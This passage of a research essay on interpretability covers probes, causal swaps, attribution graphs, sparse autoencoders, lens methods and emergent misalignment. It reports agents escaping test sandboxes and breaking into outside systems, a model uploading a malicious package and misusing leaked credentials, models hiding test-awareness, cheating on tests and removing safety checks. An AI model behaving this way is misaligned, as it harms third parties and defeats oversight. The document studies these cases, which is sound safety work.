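One experiment used probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from Pythia-160M. The model's representations of the place names already contained much of this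 information before the first layer, but its final layers still gave clearly better results than randomised ones.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. The comparison measures what BERT's training adds, and words such as "awful" give even an untrained network information about sentiment. Similarly, a probe for failed tests might work on a coding agent with random weights, because test logs usually contain a word like "FAILED".

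### Making the test harder to pass

Researchers have suggested several responses to these problems, and most can be combined.

The simplest restriction is to allow only rotations as maps. In Sutter and colleagues' results, rotations came close to a perfect match only once the largest Pythia model had learned the sentence task, whereas an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. Rotations therefore seem to track what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. They recommend rotations to researchers who have reason to think that the relevant features are directions. Without such a reason, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

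Researchers can also test an account against explicit rivals, such as randomised networks or other algorithms for the same task. The most useful swaps, such as (4, 6, 9) for the adding network, are those for which the rivals make different predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every account that survives instead of picking one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, focus on whether a finding will hold for new inputs. They sort claims by the evidence each one needs. For example, neither a probe that predicts refusals of harmful requests nor an intervention that changes how often a model refuses them shows that someone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism will work against a new type of attack. The researchers examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half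 could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

For its findings to generalise, a study needs data in which the property of interest varies independently of anything it might be confused with. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method could separate them. If every failed test in a set of logs also produces a long error message, a location that responds to long messages will pass every swap as if it represented "a test has failed", but it will miss a test that fails silently. Sutter and colleagues ran the same kind of check by using unseen names, and their flexible maps failed it.

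The most permissive response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if it is not unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make identical predictions. A similar argument came up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that swapping part of the activations can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use, so that the experiment misrepresents how the network usually works. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

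Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail on the real one. This seems right for safety. A developer hardly needs to choose between two accounts that agree about every situation the agent could meet, but does need to know which is true if they agree only about the situations someone has tested. A usefulness test could cover both cases only if "useful" includes predicting behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the explanation.

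### A passed test for the coding agent

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that seems to hold the agent's verdict on whether a test failed. The high-level model's only rule is that the report mentions a failure if and only if the stored verdict is "failed". The researcher takes pairs of sessions, one with a failed test and one without, and swaps the verdicts within each pair. If the high-level model is right, the agent should now report a failure in the session where everything passed, and leave out the failure in the other session even though the log plainly shows it. The second prediction might fail even if the account is nearly right, because attention lets the agent reread the log while it writes. The high-level model would then need a second route from the log to the report.

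Suppose all 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, the researcher found the direction using different projects, and no randomised network does nearly as well. This strong result would show that the direction affects what the agent reports, even on projects that weren't used to find it. If the sessions were a random sample, the researcher could also be 95% confident that the rule fails in fewer than about 0.3% of swaps between sessions of the same kind.

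It would not show that the agent believes the test failed, since the direction might encode the log's wording or something the agent has only provisionally accepted. It also would not show what the agent intends when it leaves out a failure. To show intent, the researcher would need a separate account of χ, the condition for intending to mislead, with its own swaps.

The larger gap is in sessions unlike the ones tested. The rule would fail in the one session in a thousand where honesty threatens the project, but a random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of including no such session. The researcher could add the threat of cancellation to the high-level model and test the new rule on sessions chosen to include that threat. They could do the same for the effect of seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, which a test on agents working alone would miss.

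Each addition covers one more circumstance that someone has thought of. To rule out the others, the researcher would have to show that nothing else in the network can change whether a stored "failed" reaches the report. Swapping a single direction cannot show that, because it leaves most of the network unexplained.

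## How completely networks have been taken apart

To rule out every other influence on the coding agent's report, researchers would need to explain every part of the network that could affect it. Nobody has done this for any large language model. The closest results trace how a model arrived at one word of its answer to one prompt.

### From activations to an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic begin by replacing the parts of a model that are hardest to read. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a *transcoder*, which learns to imitate what an MLP step does to a vector of activations. It takes the same input and produces nearly the same output, but does so through a few active features from a large dictionary. The one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. It turns the output of an MLP step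 into a sum:

MLP output = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each *f* is the strength of an active feature, and each *d* is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. The error is the part of the residual stream that the features don't account for.

The next step is to link the features. Because the residual stream is a running total, a later feature receives the sum of what earlier ones have added to it. If the researchers also hold the model's attention fixed, so that each position draws on earlier positions exactly as it did for this prompt, the contributions add up:

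input to feature *t* = Σ (strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*) + contribution of the errors, summed over every earlier feature *s*

An *attribution graph* shows the active features as points and these contributions as arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the points that contribute least. They could typically remove nine-tenths of the points and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. They then group features with similar meanings by hand and try to read the result as a computation.

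*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a graph of how a model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A second, weaker route ran straight from Dallas to Austin. To test the main route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state before answering, although it never wrote "Texas".

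### What the graphs leave out

The error term appears in the graph as points with arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows what produced it. Suppose the feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 3.0 from the Texas features, 2.0 from the features for naming a capital, 1.5 from the direct route and 1.0 from errors. The graph accounts for 6.5 out of 7.5, or 87%. But if the feature needs an input of 7.0 to become active, the 6.5 that researchers understand is not enough.

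Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP steps of a small 18-layer test model with features and left out the errors, their best version predicted the same next word as the original for only about half of the prompts. The graphs avoid this by adding the measured errors back in, which guarantees the original model's output for the prompt being studied but doesn't show what the errors would be for another prompt.

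Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also can't explain why one position attended to another. It shows only what information moved between them. If the coding agent missed a failed test because it attended to the summary line at the end of the log instead of the error in the middle, the graph would omit the step that went wrong. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to cover some of this. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a dot product, so they can divide it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

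For an alignment claim, the most important limitation is that each graph covers only one prompt. The arrows in the graph for "Dallas" may be missing from the graph for "Chicago", so researchers would have to piece together a general mechanism from many graphs. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A coding agent may have read thousands of words of logs and files before it writes its report, and each word of the report would have its own graph.

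Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, and they said that even in the successful cases they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure is better read as the chance that an expert who picks a short prompt will learn something from it than as the share of the model they understood. Such insight is useful for research but falls far short of the derivation that a reduction requires.

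### Whether the features are the right parts

A dictionary of features could be incomplete and still identify the network's real working parts. If it did, its features should be useful for practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and published the outcome in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

The main task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared probes limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder with an ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A probe limited to one feature did badly. A probe with about twenty features could fit the training data but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations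 closed about half of that gap.

The team had expected a classifier built from interpretable parts to be more robust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its December 2025 post about its change of direction, says this turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders were similarly poor at helping to remove particular knowledge from a model.

These results show that the activations contained a linear direction for harmful intent and that the dictionary did not capture it well. Training on conversations improved the dictionary, which suggests that part of the problem was the data used to build it. The ordinary probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples of harmful intent, whereas an autoencoder has to find its features without labels. DeepMind's team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody expected. But anyone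 hoping to use dictionary features as the lower-level terms of a bridge law would want them to work on new cases at least as well as a direction found without a dictionary.

Barez and colleagues list problems beyond feature splitting and the many rival circuits that can fit a single network. Some features in a dictionary never activate, and some duplicate others. Autoencoders trained on the same activations but from different random starting points can learn different features, which is a problem if the features are supposed to belong to the network.

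### Two laboratories change their aims

DeepMind's team says in its post that it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, concrete tests chosen so that success on them would be evidence of progress on the real goal. The team criticises its own earlier work for lacking such tests. It spent much of 2024 building autoencoders with smaller errors for a given number of active features, but could not say how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would let anyone do.

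The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's group found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, which didn't require finding a circuit. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

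In its post, the DeepMind team says the field has made real partial progress, based on a "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models", but that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin much the same, and Wiblin summarized Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead".

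Another reason is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", according to DeepMind's team, as quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). These behaviours involve large models, complicated surroundings and long chains of reasoning. Henry applies this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had tampered with. According to Henry, neither the investigators' 91-page report nor OpenAI's own mentions activations or interpretability. This suggests that nobody involved considered the existing tools an obvious choice, but we can't tell from the reports whether the tools would have failed, because the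 main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year after DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes what a model is thinking at different levels of abstraction.

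One of Lindsey's reasons is that the need has grown. Developers often check on a model by reading its written reasoning, which becomes less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, and the investigations often depend on knowing what the model was thinking when it acted. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text has worked better than expected. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

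Each laboratory made a judgment about where its researchers' time would do the most good in the next few years. Neither claims to have shown that a full account is impossible, and the judgment could be right even if a full account were certain to arrive in twenty years. The part of Anthropic's change that matters more for reduction is its interest in higher levels of description. If researchers can reliably read a model's thoughts without first working out its circuits, they might settle the higher-level terms of a bridge law before anyone understands the lower-level side, as happened with temperature.

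### Reading concepts without a circuit

The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is one method of this kind. It shows which words a model's activations in a middle layer are inclined to lead to. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the amount by which one number later in the network would change if one number in the activation vector changed slightly. The table differs from one context to the next, so the researchers average it over a large number of positions in many texts. They then multiply an activation vector *h* by the average table, J̄, and compare the result with the learned vector *w* for each word, as the model does in its last layer:

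score of a word = *w* · (J̄*h*)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "failed". An activation of (1, 0) in a middle layer looks like "the" if we compare it directly with the word vectors. But if the later layers usually turn it into something like (0.1, 0.9), the lens scores "failed" at 0.9 and "the" at 0.1.

A single outlier can badly distort a simple average. If a rate of change is 0.9 at 99 positions and −80 at one other, the average is only 0.09. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The result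 is still a single table for each layer, so it is far simpler than the network.

With the lens, and without an attribution graph, a researcher might find "failed" among the top words while the coding agent is writing "All tests pass". Anthropic says its research with the lens revealed a kind of mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output.

The lens has two limits as a source of bridge laws. First, it reads single words, and "failed" could appear whether the agent has concluded that test 14 failed, that it has not failed, or that the developer will ask whether it failed. Chalmers's distinction between finding a concept and finding a proposition therefore applies. Second, the lens identifies a state by the words it usually leads to. A definition of "takes the test to have failed" is not supposed to mention the report, but defining the state by its tendency to produce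 the word "failed" comes close to doing so. The definition avoids circularity only because it relies on the average effect over many contexts, so the agent can have the state and still write something else.

*Natural language autoencoders* go further and describe activations in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, and both are rewarded for an accurate reconstruction. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by independent methods.

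Anthropic did this work, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), because the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs still takes a trained researcher to interpret. The new descriptions are easy to read, but the training doesn't directly reward them for being true, so a false detail could survive if it doesn't harm the rebuilding. The translator is also a large language model that nobody has taken apart, so a reduction that depended on its readings would rely on an unexplained network. The readings get their value as evidence from independent checks, like those in the audit.

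### The renewed case for neurons

The use of dictionaries and transcoders rests on the belief that a network's own neurons are too muddled to study. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly a mistake. He had helped establish it when he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the field to superposition. In that circuit, an image network seemed to spread a "car" feature over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

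His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which that circuit was found. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular types. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, the small versions should have been the most muddled, because they have the least room.

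Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons expanding beyond their original function. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

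Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. He says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. This is a serious qualification, because a loose enough definition of "related" would make almost any neuron seem to do a single job. The concern applies less to the retrained image network, because the same standard gave such different results before and after retraining.

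*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things. Knowing what makes each neuron active doesn't explain most of how the neurons work together. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so 3% of its poles is nearly 100,000, and a rare reason for concealing a failed test could involve just a few of them.

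Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B from the texts that activate it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Transluce went on to trace circuits directly through MLP neurons. They found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that performed steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

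Because neurons are the network's own parts, this approach needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction error for the MLP steps. The other losses described earlier remain. Each circuit still covers only a particular task, a description based on a neuron's strongest activations may miss what its weaker ones do, and controlling an answer through the chosen neurons does not show that nothing else normally contributes to it.

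### Whether complex systems resist this kind of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attribute the disappointments to the complexity of neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from the interaction of a huge number of parts, and they argue that complex systems like this can rarely be explained from the bottom up. A model may take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to properties such as honesty. Hendrycks commented under DeepMind's post that he had been sceptical for years and thought the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

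This argument rests partly on a track record and partly on a principle. The track record is real but short. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023 and published the attribution graphs in 2025. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity from laws they already had, so a few years of incomplete results show little more than that the problem is hard. DeepMind's team wrote in its post that it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment.

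The principle proves less than it seems to, because complexity alone does not prevent explanation from below. A magnet near its critical point is a complex system, yet physicists can explain its critical exponents from the spins, since most microscopic details don't affect those exponents. The absence of any separation of scales for the behaviour in question would prevent such an explanation, but nobody has shown whether a network has one for honest reporting. The terabyte doesn't settle much either, since most of it presumably stores facts and skills that have nothing to do with failed tests.

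*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal against the change of direction, citing progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network. In one example, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. At the same level of performance, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. The researchers could follow every step of one circuit, which chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. Two neurons detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and one attention head copied that information to the end of the text.

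This is the closest anyone has come to the full low-level account that a reduction would start from, but the model was built to be easy to read. Such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary models of equal ability, so developers are unlikely to build a coding agent this way soon. Still, the work shows that a network trained on real text can contain a computation that people can follow from input to output, which is evidence against the view that trained networks are inherently incomprehensible.

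How fast the gap will close is harder to predict. Cammarata expects AI agents to run interpretability experiments on a scale that people could not. If they do, the pace of the past few years will be a poor guide to future progress. But an explanation that only AI systems could follow would not meet Hendrycks and Hiscott's demand that a person be able to understand it. It might still help predict the behaviour of the agent it describes, or support a derivation that a computer could check step by step.

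## Behavioural traits traced to internal structure

Researchers can connect a single trait to something inside a network without analysing the whole network. The best-studied example is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

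In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result and showed that it does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 other prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

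Wang and colleagues hoped that a description of the network's internals would connect a tendency to give bad advice about cars with a tendency to recommend bank robbery, which the first tendency does not imply.

### Features and directions that control misalignment

They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, and searched it in four steps:

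1. Run the model on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and measure how much each feature's average activation changes.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rises most.
3. *Steer* the original model with each of these features, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token, and measure how misaligned the answers become.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the successful features, to work out what they represent.

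Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters in web text and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of joking bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

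One possible explanation for misalignment after fine-tuning on wrong answers is that the model had already learned to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a bad character makes the wrong answers more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example, which suggests that training strengthened something already in the model.

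A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features whose activation fell most. One is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought all the misaligned copies below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. Bad fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen features that drive misalignment and weaken others that protect against it.

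Other researchers found directions without a sparse autoencoder. In their 2025 work on convergent linear representations, Soligo and colleagues compared a misaligned model's activations during good and bad answers:

direction = average activation over misaligned answers − average activation over aligned answers

According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, also from 2025, are differences of the same kind for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers have also found that a single direction can control whether a model refuses a request.

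*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open-weight models and replicated the basic result. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back close to normal.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce the misaligned direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards it. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas two random sets of five would share even one head only about 7% of the time. They then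 replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. In another test, Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured. The heads therefore seem to work similarly in each copy, though the generation test used only nine prompts. The three copies also began as the same model, so the experiment does not show that separately trained networks would use matching heads.

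### Whether the direction predicts the trait

Among the copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on generated data, the toxic persona feature's activation separated all the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. It could also warn of misalignment earlier than the behavioural test. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became substantially more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

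The feature was also unusually active in a copy fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. That copy scored 0% for misalignment, but in separate tests it was more likely to remove safety checks and to answer confidently when it lacked a tool the question required.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, even good ones, made some copies incoherent and led them to score high for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which some garbled answers happen to look malicious.

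Suppose we used the feature in a bridge law, such as "a model is misaligned if and only if its toxic persona feature exceeds a certain activation". The copies trained on human answers and the cheating copy would break this law in opposite directions. A defender could reply that the misalignment score is wrong in both cases and that the internal measure corrects it, as Newton's theory corrected Galileo's law. That reply is fair where other evidence supports the correction. The tests of deception and sabotage support it for the cheating copy, but for the copy with 5% bad data, the only support is that larger amounts of the same data led to visible misalignment.

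Another internal sign of emergent misalignment has proved less reliable. Earlier researchers had reported that the path of a model's added weights turns abruptly during fine-tuning, at about the point where misalignment appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, but the turn appeared only in the first phase and did not consistently accompany misalignment.

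Rao and colleagues also found that the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Neither result tests the persona features directly, but both give a reason to check the length of the answers in OpenAI's own experiment, in which about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

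### Whether steering changes only that trait

"Misalignment" may not be a single trait. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in very different ways. Internal features also differ in the kinds of bad behaviour they produce. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

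A feature can also affect behaviours that seem unrelated. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied one model that had become broadly misaligned and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They pointed out that the features whose activation changes most need not be the ones that cause a behaviour, so they estimated each feature's contribution to a given answer. They multiplied how far the activation was from its average along the feature's direction by how much a small change in that direction would alter the answer's log-probability.

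The same feature ranked highest for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. It responds to heated political argument, and they called it "provocative". Someone who knew only that it controlled one of these behaviours would probably not have guessed that it controlled the other.

Persona vectors vary in how specific they are. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits of an AI agent. All five vectors mainly made the agent act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector, for example, shifted autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a more specific effect. Steering with its nervousness vector changed nervousness more than carelessness,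 even though the vectors for the two traits are correlated at 0.60.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines the side effects of steering a model during fine-tuning to keep it from learning bad traits. Fine-tuning on examples of these traits raised the share of answers showing them from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering only partly prevented this increase, although the answers remained coherent. It usually made the models' handling of harmful requests safer, but not when the researchers targeted sycophancy in a Llama model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. *VSPO* (2026) adds that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they steer.

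The same problem could arise with the coding agent. Suppose adding a direction makes it mention more failed tests. The direction might represent honesty about failures, or it might just make the agent pessimistic. To tell these apart, a researcher could steer the agent in sessions where every test passed and see whether it reports failures that never happened.

### Whether the concept did the selecting

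In most of these experiments, the researchers began with a trait and looked for something inside the network that matched it. Soligo's method needs answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a persona vector starts from a plain-language description of the trait. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that most raised the misalignment score, so the finding that these features control misalignment is partly a result of that selection.

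This does not make the findings circular, since physicists studying temperature also started from the higher-level concept. But the connection is more convincing if researchers also find the internal property without using the label to search for it.

Wang and colleagues repeated the first part of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. An auditor who read those 100 might have suspected a problem, but would still have had to test for the bad behaviour to confirm that the features caused it.

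*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares their effects with those of random directions. This supports the claim that fine-tuning uses something already in the network, because the directions could not have come from a misaligned model. To look for an even earlier origin, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text behind the causal features, and retrieved recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

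An auditor usually has to find the trait as well as its cause. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues challenged teams to investigate a model trained with a hidden objective. Wang and colleagues report that some teams, who did not know the problematic behaviour in advance, used sparse autoencoders to identify it and trace it to the training data. These teams worked from internal evidence to a higher-level description, rather than starting with a known label and searching for a direction that fits it.

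The audit is therefore good evidence that internal tools are useful, but weaker evidence for reduction. A feature can lead an auditor to a revealing training document even if it responds to many other things and has little influence on the behaviour. After reading the document, the auditor can test the model for the objective without knowing how the network pursues it. Some teams used the tools, but this does not show how much the tools helped, since training data and conversations with a model can also reveal an objective.

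Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their investigation was easier than a realistic audit. They already knew about the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a brief round of training. An auditor looking for a hidden fault in a newly trained coding agent might have none of these advantages.

### Why a Claude model kept attacking

Anthropic lacked some of these advantages when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security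 company's database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted this explanation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew it and said the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

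Most of the evidence for the change came from behaviour. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Investigators also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point of the edit. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

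Anthropic then used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The first, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, descriptions from the second tool, the natural language autoencoder, indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

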